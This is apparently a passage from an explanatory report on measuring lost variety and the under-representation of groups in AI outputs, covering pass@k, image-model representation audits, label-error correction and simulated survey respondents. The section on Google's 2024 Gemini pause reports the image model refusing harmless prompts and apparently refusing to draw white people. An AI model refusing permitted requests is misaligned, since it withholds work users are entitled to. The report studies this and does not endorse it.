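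Reading the answers is more informative than comparing their embeddings. When 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote 50 metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. Other answers compared it to a sculptor or a pickpocket, for example, and 23 kinds of comparison appeared in fewer than seven answers each. Many of the rare ones came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors in one answer. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so these results are a poor guide to the other topics.

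*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts the distinct answers a model gives to the same prompt. Two answers count as the same if a user who had seen one would gain little from the other. A classifier trained to make this judgement agreed with human labels on 71% or 79% of test pairs (the paper gives both figures), so the counts are approximate. In ten samples per prompt, GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76. The smallest Llama model averaged 6.74 but scored lower than GPT-4o on a measure that combines novelty with quality, so its extra variety included many poor answers.

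Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts, and together they gave more varied answers than most of the models. But if one person were asked eight times to name the best car, they would probably name the same car each time. Whether a chatbot should answer like one consistent adviser or like a crowd depends on its purpose.

None of these three studies compares its chatbots with their base models, so they show that finished models repeat themselves but not how much of the repetition post-training caused.

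### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling* replaces a request for one joke about coffee with a request for five jokes and their probabilities. Across poems, stories and jokes, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as ordinary prompts. The paper reports that it recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety, so the post-trained model could still produce some of the missing content.

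Most of the gain for jokes came from asking for a list. The variety score was 30.0 when the model was asked for one joke at a time, 58.8 when asked for five, and 62.5 when asked for five with probabilities. For poems, the corresponding scores were 11.4, 18.3 and 21.9, so the probabilities accounted for a larger share of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the technique performed similarly to or worse than asking a model for all its answers. On one set of simple questions, asking for probabilities lowered GPT-4o's coverage within 100 answers from 92.8% to 87.2%, but raised a small Llama model's from 92.4% to 93.8%.

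An auditor can ask a model for a list to find out whether it can still give a particular answer, but the list is a poor measure of how often it does. Models avoid repeating items within a list, and any probabilities they write beside the items are generated text, not measurements of the output distribution. A user who asks for one festival may never see the Eisteddfod, even if it appears fourth when the model lists several.

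### Counting solved problems with pass@k

In mathematics and programming, a program can check whether an answer is right, so auditors can count the problems a model has lost the ability to solve. The usual measure is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If one attempt succeeds with probability *s*,

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%. Researchers average each score over all the problems in a test.

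Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, while the trained model solves A 90% of the time and B once in 100,000 attempts. Average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to about 50%, because the trained model rarely solves B even in 256 attempts.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with automatic checking. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the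 base model's did not close the gap.

With hundreds of attempts, a model may reach the right number by luck despite a wrong argument. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The base and trained models had each solved 25 of these problems. The base model gave at least one valid argument for 24 of them, and the trained model did so for 23. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the base models' advantage on this set of questions. Programming tests, which are very hard to pass by guessing, showed the same trend.

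Yue and colleagues make the stronger claim that all of the trained models' reasoning already existed in the base models. This is less certain, because their direct test, which measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's reasoning, used only two competition problems.

### Problems gained and lost

A fall in average pass@*k* doesn't show which problems a model stopped solving, and two versions of a model with equal scores can solve different problems. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares, problem by problem, what a model solves before and after post-training. It defines a model's empirical support as the set of problems the model solves at least once in a fixed number of attempts. Support shrinkage is the set of problems that only the earlier version solves, and support expansion is the set that only the post-trained version solves.

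| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 |
| OVR 7B (problems with images) | 781 | 3 | 4 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row, but chance could account for the difference in the last three. If training had changed nothing, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 23 would occur about a third of the time, but one of 48 to 175 would almost never occur.

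A solution may still be possible after shrinkage. By the rule of three, a problem with no success in 8,192 attempts could have a chance of success as high as 0.037% per attempt.

The ProRL team trained for much longer than was usual and argued that reinforcement learning does add new solutions. Wu and colleagues summarise the argument as saying that base models keep up only in specialised fields where they were already well trained. Four of Wu's co-authors also worked on ProRL, and Wu and colleagues' results partly support the argument. On one type of puzzle, the earlier version solved 35% of problems within 16,384 attempts, while ProRL solved 49%. On a graph-colouring task, the earlier version solved none at the first attempt and 90% within 4,096, while ProRL solved 88% at the first. The graph-colouring gain may seem small to someone asking what a model could ever produce, but a user who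 makes only one attempt would now usually succeed instead of failing.

A difference in formatting can also be mistaken for a difference in ability. ProRL had learned the format that the checking program required by training on these puzzles, while the earlier version often wrote right answers in other forms. Wu and colleagues rewrote the instructions and converted such answers before counting. Otherwise, they would have recorded some right answers as missing because of their format.

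The reward formula doesn't predict these losses. If every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one 0, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a problem by the same factor, which is at least 1, so pass@*k* can't fall. But real training learns from only a few sampled attempts. A solution with a probability of 1% has only an 8% chance of appearing in eight attempts, so training will usually reinforce more common solutions instead. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32, pass@*k* improved slightly.

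*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, and says the penalty for leaving the original distribution only counteracts that pressure. It proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability, so that rare successes count for more. Strengthening the penalty is not a reliable remedy, since adding a small one made pass@128 much lower in Yue and colleagues' experiments.

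Imitating a stronger model, by contrast, increased coverage. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base at every number of attempts. Olmo 3, however, lost most of its variety during the imitation stage. The two results are compatible, because a model can solve more problems while solving each in fewer ways.

All of these reasoning results come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the much larger training runs behind current commercial models.

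### Separating lost answers from lost errors

Developers want post-training to remove false and harmful answers, so a fall in variety is not in itself a fault. If training removed only those answers, the probability of every valid answer would rise by the same factor, and the ratio between any two of them would stay the same.

| | Base model | Only errors removed | Rare valid answer lost too |
|---|---|---|---|
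| Common valid answer | 30% | 72% | 92% |
| Rare valid answer | 10% | 24% | 4% |
| Wrong answers | 60% | 4% | 4% |

The ratio of the common valid answer to the rare one is 3 to 1 in the first two columns and 23 to 1 in the last. An answer can become more frequent while its share of the valid answers falls. For example, if the rare answer rose to 12% and the common one to 84%, the ratio would be 7 to 1.

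Karouzos and colleagues made a similar separation on tasks with checkable answers. They measured how much variety fell after post-training, first among all answers and then among only the correct ones. On a test of following formatting instructions, the fall among correct answers was 83% as large as the fall among all answers, so most of the loss was in the variety of valid answers. The figure was 57–64% for mathematics, 38% for one programming test and less than 10% for another. An auditor who repeats this should use only prompts on which both the base and post-trained models gave at least two correct answers. Otherwise the post-trained model's figures will include harder problems that the base model rarely solved.

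Narrowing can also remove correct answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers to the same question was less accurate than taking the model's single most probable answer, because the models' answers had concentrated on the misconception.

There is no program to check answers to open-ended requests, so people must judge whether each kind of answer that disappeared after post-training was worth keeping. They should judge answers from the model before and after post-training without knowing which version wrote them. Auditors should count refusals separately.

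### When different companies' models agree

An auditor without access to a base model might use other companies' models as the reference, but this works only if those models have different gaps. Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between answers from different models. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared whole phrases in an advertisement for phone cases. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that some of this similarity comes from answering the same request, but the 15 models in their study still preferred the same metaphor for time.

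Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data and text written by other models as possible causes, but they test neither. Olmo 3's Think models are an example of the second, because they were trained on answers from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Two models trained on the same model's answers are likely to omit the same things, and comparing them with each other would not reveal those omissions. The same is true of omissions shared by the models in Noels and colleagues' panel.

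People's answers are a more independent reference, though a small group of colleagues will have its own gaps. Neither study of the time metaphors collected human answers. If 80% of people would also compare time to a river, the models' preference for rivers would not be a loss.

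## Measuring the under-representation of social groups

When the missing content is a group of people, auditors often disagree about how often the group should appear, which depends partly on what they think the model is for. Labelling is also harder, because a generated face does not belong to a real person who could say which group they are in.

### The steps of a representation audit

To measure how well a model represents a group, an auditor chooses prompts that don't mention the group, generates many outputs from each, labels who appears, picks a benchmark, and tests whether chance could explain the difference between the outputs and the benchmark. For example, an auditor might ask an image model for 1,000 pictures of a lawyer and label 130 of the people as Black. If the labels are right, the model's rate for that prompt is 13%, give or take about 2 percentage points.

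Small changes in a neutral prompt can reverse the result. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) used four prompts that most people would treat as interchangeable and generated 400 photorealistic images per prompt from each of two commercial models. A face-analysis program then labelled each person's apparent gender and race.

| Prompt | Men in GPT Image 1.5's pictures | Men in Gemini Flash 2.5 Image's pictures |
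|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| an individual | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| a person | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| someone | 27.5% | 0.5% |

An auditor who tried only "a human being" would have concluded that GPT Image hardly ever draws women, while one who tried only "someone" would have concluded that it draws too few men. Averaged over the four prompts, about 71% of the people it drew were men. If the 1,600 pictures were independent draws, the standard error of that average would be about 1 percentage point. But if the auditor wants to know about neutral prompts in general, these four are a sample of possible wordings, and the standard error is about 16 points. Adding pictures per wording would barely reduce that error, so the auditor would need to add wordings.

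Pooling models is risky as well. The two together drew 61.5% women, which is closer to balance than either one was.

### Three benchmarks and three verdicts

*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) discusses the choice of benchmark using the example of lawyers, only 5% of whom are Black in the United States. The 13% in the example above could be too high, about right or too low, depending on the benchmark.

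| Benchmark | Black share | Verdict on 13% |
|---|---|---|
| US lawyers | 5% | Over-represented |
| US population | About 13% | Proportionate |
| Equal shares for White, Black, Asian and Hispanic people | 25% | Under-represented |

Using an occupation's real members as the baseline separates the under-representation a model adds from what already exists in society. If only 1% of the lawyers a model produced were Black, the model would have widened an existing gap. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues used US labour statistics this way in *Stable Bias* (2023) to judge whether image systems reduce, reproduce or worsen real disparities.

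Pictures can also affect who imagines becoming a lawyer, which is a reason to use a different benchmark. Mucher and colleagues give the example of a girl who repeatedly asks her school's AI for a picture of a lawyer and keeps getting a white man. They suggest that some school districts may want pictures that match the local population, while others may prefer pictures of a more equal future to ones that accurately show the present.

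Equal shares are also a practical choice when no statistics exist. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) uses them for prompts such as "a smiling person", for which nobody has counted the real distribution. But the size of an equal share depends on how the auditor divides people into groups. Splitting "Asian" into East Asian and South Asian would lower every group's target from 25% to 20%.

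Auditors must also choose which population to use as the benchmark. Mucher and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo differed most from US census figures, but noted that the large share of Asian people in its images is closer to their share of the world population.

Neither team claims to know the correct target. Nizam and Davis have the user declare one before generating anything, which also stops an auditor from choosing a flattering benchmark afterwards. Mucher and colleagues report the gaps and leave institutions to decide which ones matter, for legal reasons. The US Supreme Court has called racial balancing "patently unconstitutional", and a public body that made AI companies meet demographic targets might be compelling speech.

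### Correcting for labelling errors

Audits of thousands of images usually rely on a program to label people, and its mistakes matter most for rare groups. Two error rates are needed for a correction. Sensitivity is the share of the group's members that the program labels as members, and specificity is the share of everyone else that it labels as non-members. If the group's true share is *p*, then

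observed share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity).

The first term counts the members it recognises, and the second counts other people it mistakes for members. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If labelling has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, a group that the model never depicts will still receive about 2% of the labels. If the group receives 3% of the labels, its true share is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01/0.78, or 1.3%, and more than half of the people labelled as members are mislabelled.

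The corrected share is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. The same 3% would mean that the group was entirely absent if the specificity were 0.97, or that its true share was 2.5% if the specificity were 0.99. Estimating a specificity of 0.98 to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 hand-labelled pictures of people outside the group.

In Balestri's results, the program labelled 38 of GPT Image's 1,600 people (2.4%) as Black, and none of Gemini's 1,600. A specificity of 0.98 would produce about 32 false positives in each set, almost enough to explain all 38 labels for GPT Image. But the program had no false positives on Gemini's pictures, so its false positive rate there was probably below 0.2%. Unless it made many more mistakes on GPT Image's pictures, most of the 38 labels were correct.

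An auditor can have people check a random part of the sample instead of borrowing error rates from elsewhere. Suppose the program labels 3% of all the pictures as showing the group. In a random 1,000 of them, it labels 30, while people label 13. The program's figure is 1.7 percentage points too high in that subset, so the corrected estimate for the whole sample is 1.3%. This is the basic idea of prediction-powered inference. *Hybrid Panels* (Romberg, Gummer and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the methods for correcting language models' estimates with human data.

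### Reading identity from a face

Sensitivity and specificity require a correct label for each picture, but a generated person has no ancestry or gender identity to check. The best available standard is how people perceive the face, and they don't always agree. Mucher and colleagues had two team members label 300 generated portraits and compared their labels with those from a Gemini model. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.786 between the two people and averaged 0.715 between each person and the model.

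For the Hispanic label, agreement among all three was only 0.463 on a similar scale, unsurprisingly, since people of Hispanic origin can have any appearance. The model tended to apply the label to people whom the human labellers saw as White. Any excess of Hispanic people in the results may therefore be a labelling error, and any excess of White people is probably larger than measured.

Some auditors measure skin tone instead of labelling race. Nizam and Davis argue that skin tone is visible in the picture, whereas race depends on social context and can't be reliably read from appearance. But lighting and makeup affect the measurement, and the two approaches can rank models differently. For example, the Gemini model that produced nobody labelled as Black produced people with darker measured skin tones, on average, than GPT Image did. Balestri suggests that part of the difference came from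 blush on the many women in the Gemini images.

Luccioni and colleagues avoided labelling individuals. They generated 2,040 portraits from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, and sorted them by similarity into 24 clusters. They then counted how many pictures of workers fell into clusters whose prompts often included words such as "woman" or "Black". One weakness of this method is that if a system draws Black people in a stereotyped way when a prompt names their ethnicity, a worker who doesn't fit the stereotype may fall into another cluster.

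### What image audits have found

The 2023 audit covered 146 occupations and three systems popular at the time. For two of the systems, the table compares the share of workers in US labour statistics with the share of pictures in the matching clusters. Luccioni's team ranked the occupations once by their real share of women and once by their real share of Black workers.

| Occupations | Women: real share | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | DALL·E 2 | Black workers: real share | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | DALL·E 2 |
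|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5% | 8.5% | 1.4% | 4.7% | 6.6% | 3.9% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 6.0% | 10.5% | 7.3% | 3.4% |
| Highest fifth | 86.8% | 83.0% | 56.3% | 22.1% | 16.8% | 4.5% |

About 4% of the workers DALL·E 2 depicted were Black, whether the real share was 5% or 22%. An audit limited to the occupations with the fewest Black workers would have found almost no under-representation. Stable Diffusion 1.4 came close to the real share of women in the occupations with the fewest and the most women, but fell 15 percentage points short in mixed occupations.

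These systems are long out of date, but newer ones have similar gaps. Mucher and colleagues tested three more recent models with 50 occupations, 50 American places and 50 surnames, generating 100 portraits for each. They compared each set with census figures using total variation distance, the share of portraits that would have to change category to match the census. The average was 0.31 for both Flux Schnell and Google's Imagen 4 Fast, and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. With 100 portraits, chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.06 for a typical US mix of groups.

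The two models with the same average had different gaps. Imagen drew only 172 people labelled as Black in about 15,000 portraits, the fewest of the three models. It drew a smaller share of Black people than the census reports for every prompt where the real share was above 5%. The largest shortfalls were for places and surnames with a Black share above 40%. For the prompt "a person from Baltimore", Imagen drew far too many White people, unlike the other two models. All three did well on surnames closely tied to a national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim.

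An early study, *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023), added geography and age to the usual gender and race. A regional audit can miss people from any place that isn't on its list. Mucher's team tested only places in the United States, so their results can't show whether a model leaves out people from Lagos or rural Wales. Models can also leave out age groups; in Balestri's audit, the default person was between 20 and 35, and children and old people seldom appeared.

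A group can also appear often enough while some kinds of people within it are missing. Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, generated 51,300 faces with 27 systems, using prompts that didn't mention looks. For all 23 systems with enough rated images, human raters judged the generated faces more attractive than photographs of real people, by 0.34 to 2.06 points on a seven-point scale. The gap appeared within each of six broad racial and ethnic categories. Plain-looking people were therefore probably under-represented in all six, which a count of people by race would not reveal.

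That audit also shows that a developer who relies on automated measures can record an improvement that people don't see. When programs scored attractiveness, the gap shrank with each of three successive Midjourney versions, from 0.88 to 0.36 standard deviations. When people rated it, the gap grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points.

### When a correction creates errors

In February 2024 Google paused its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate pictures of people, about three weeks after launching the feature. Gizmodo (2024) lists pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparent refusals to draw white people, among the causes of the outcry.

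Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the product to show a range of people for requests such as football players or someone walking a dog, because its users live all over the world. The tuning did not account for requests that clearly should not show a range. The model also became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

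An audit with only neutral prompts would have missed both errors and might have rated the tuning a success. The reference distribution changes with the prompt, since a wide range of faces suits "a football player" but not "a German soldier in 1943". Auditors therefore also need prompts that determine who should appear. Raghavan's own examples, "a Black teacher in a classroom" and "a white veterinarian with a dog", would make a good pair, because comparing refusals across such prompts shows whether a model refuses to depict one group more often than another.

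### Language models as survey respondents

Text models can leave out groups when they invent people. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compares the race and gender of invented workers in 41 occupations with US labour figures. One pattern it looks for is stereotype exaggeration, in which the model makes mostly female jobs more female and mostly male jobs more male. Averages across occupations can hide this completely. If a model portrays an occupation that is 90% female as 100% female and one that is 10% female as 0% female, the average share of women stays at 50%.

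Most of the recent evidence comes from a different use, in which researchers give a language model a description of a person and ask it to answer a survey as that person. Romberg and colleagues note that companies already sell panels of these simulated respondents. The group's average answer can be wrong, or the answers can vary too little around a correct average, and these two errors need separate tests.

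Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, name two related faults, misportrayal and flattening. To test for misportrayal, they collected open-ended answers from 3,200 people, some speaking for their own group and others imitating a group they didn't belong to. They checked whether the answers of four 2023 models were closer to those of group members or to the imitations. On questions about the experience of belonging to a group, they made 24 comparisons for each identity, applying six measures of similarity to each model. The models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people.

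In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, writing as a person with impaired vision, mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. Sighted people may expect blindness to shape a blind person's view of immigration, but their expectation is poor evidence that it does. Giving the model a name typical of a group, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the group's label reduced the problem for Black men and women but did not eliminate it.

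Post-training, or routinely taking the most probable answer, is a more plausible cause of flattening than the one Wang and colleagues give, which is that likelihood training rewards a model for the more likely answer. If 70% of a group would say yes and 30% no, a model minimises its training loss by predicting 70% and 30%, not by always saying yes. The tested models included chat models that had been through post-training, and raising the temperature restored some of the variety.

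### How an average can match while a minority vanishes

Suppose 80% of a group rate a policy 4 out of 10 and the other 20% rate it 9. The average is 5. If every simulated member answers 5, the average is right, but the simulation omits the enthusiastic minority and gives only an answer that no real member gave.

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compares a real survey with predictions that the researchers registered before it took place. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median error in the average answer was 0.06, and the error was within 0.10 for 14 of 22 questions. But the simulated people agreed with each other more than real people did. Training the model on an earlier round of the survey helped it rank the questions by how much people disagreed, though it still underestimated the amount of disagreement.

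Simulated survey answers can vary far less than real ones. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares simulated Singaporeans' answers with those in the World Values Survey. The simulated answers varied less on every question, keeping on average only 24% of the real standard deviation with one method and 23% with another. On eight questions, seven of them about ethical norms, every simulated person gave the same answer. Answers about homosexuality were an exception, keeping 70% and 66% of the variation. This may be because it is the moral question on which Singapore's disagreements are best known, in which case less publicised disagreements may be the first to disappear.

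When a survey question allows several answers, simulated respondents may never choose some of the options, as *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) describes. Simulated answers can also be varied but wrong, so *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) measures separately whether simulated people cluster and whether they fall outside the range of real people.

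Programs other than language models also lose variety. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that language models kept more of it than a random forest, a standard prediction method, trained on answers from the same population. The ratio of simulated to real variation was 0.84 to 0.85 for the language models and 0.72 for the random forest. However, the random forest predicted individual answers better by 6 percentage points.

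When people with the same known traits give different answers, predicting each person's answer accurately can conflict with preserving minority answers. Suppose 70% of people with the same age, sex and education say yes and 30% say no. Predicting yes for all of them is right 70% of the time but removes the minority answer. Drawing answers at random in those proportions keeps the minority answer but is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. An auditor who scores simulated respondents by accuracy alone therefore favours the method that erases minority answers.

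A model may also match a group's average while doing little to simulate its members. Using European data, *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) found that a simple average of neighbouring countries' survey results estimated a country's average better than the language model did. The model had almost no ability to predict individuals.

Rothschild and colleagues rate simulated responses as the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys. They cite research in which simulated answers varied much less than real ones and depended heavily on the prompt and model version. They also expect simulations to be less accurate for populations that are more expensive to reach, which are the populations researchers would be most tempted to simulate.

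### Tracing an absence to the training data

Data filtering can reduce the representation of some groups before training starts. A keyword filter discards any page that contains a listed word, regardless of who wrote it or why, so it can remove a support page for gay teenagers along with pornography. Luccioni and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dodge and colleagues of C4, a large filtered collection of web text, as evidence that keyword filters most affect groups that are already marginalised.

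Image data has similar problems. According to Luccioni and colleagues, OpenAI found that filtering explicit pictures out of DALL·E 2's training data made its biases worse, and had to compensate for this afterwards. Developers also filter for pictures that look good, and Alvero and colleagues cite 2026 research showing that the models used for this give higher quality scores to images of some demographic groups than to images of others.

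An auditor can estimate how much a filter contributes to a group's under-representation by comparing the share of each group's material that survives. Filtering multiplies a group's odds (its share divided by everyone else's) by the ratio of the group's survival rate to everyone else's. The word list that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested removed mentions of Western women at nearly twice the rate for Western men, but both rates were low. If the two groups had been mentioned equally often before filtering, women's share of these mentions would have fallen only from 50% to 49.5%.

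Much larger gaps imply a much harsher filter or some other cause. Filters would have to keep pictures of Black people at about a thirteenth of the rate for everyone else to cut their share, by filtering alone, from 13% of a model's training pictures to the 1.1% seen in Imagen's portraits. Without the data, nobody outside Google can check whether filtering had this effect. A developer could count each group before and after every filter, and again in the model's outputs, to see where most of the loss occurs.

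### Small groups and oversampling

Auditing how often a model depicts a small group takes many outputs. Suppose the group's benchmark share is 1% and the model depicts it half that often. With perfect labels, an auditor needs about 2,600 pictures for an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall at the usual 5% significance level. If the labels have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, the auditor needs about 13,000, because false positives outnumber true positives and obscure the shortfall.

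Combinations of groups are rarer still. If a group makes up 1% of the people in a model's pictures and a tenth of those are women over 60, 100,000 pictures would contain only about 100 of these women. Mucher and colleagues also had a small sample when they studied variety within groups. Imagen's darkest-skinned faces resembled each other much more than its medium-toned ones, but only 40 of its portraits were in the darkest range.

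Survey statisticians oversample small groups, and an auditor can do the same by naming the group in the prompt. Alvero and colleagues combined 14 racial, ethnic and national terms with two sexes and eight occupations, so Nigerian women and Korean men got as many pictures as anyone else. But the 51,300 faces were spread over 224 combinations and 27 systems, which leaves about eight for each combination in each system. The sample is large enough to compare Nigerian with White faces across all occupations, but too small to judge how one system draws Nigerian women who are doctors.

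Pictures from prompts that name a group show how a model draws that group and whether it draws more than one version of it. Once people have checked who appears in them, the pictures also give the auditor enough examples to measure the labelling program's sensitivity for that group. The auditor has to leave them out of any estimate of how often the group appears when the prompt doesn't ask for it.
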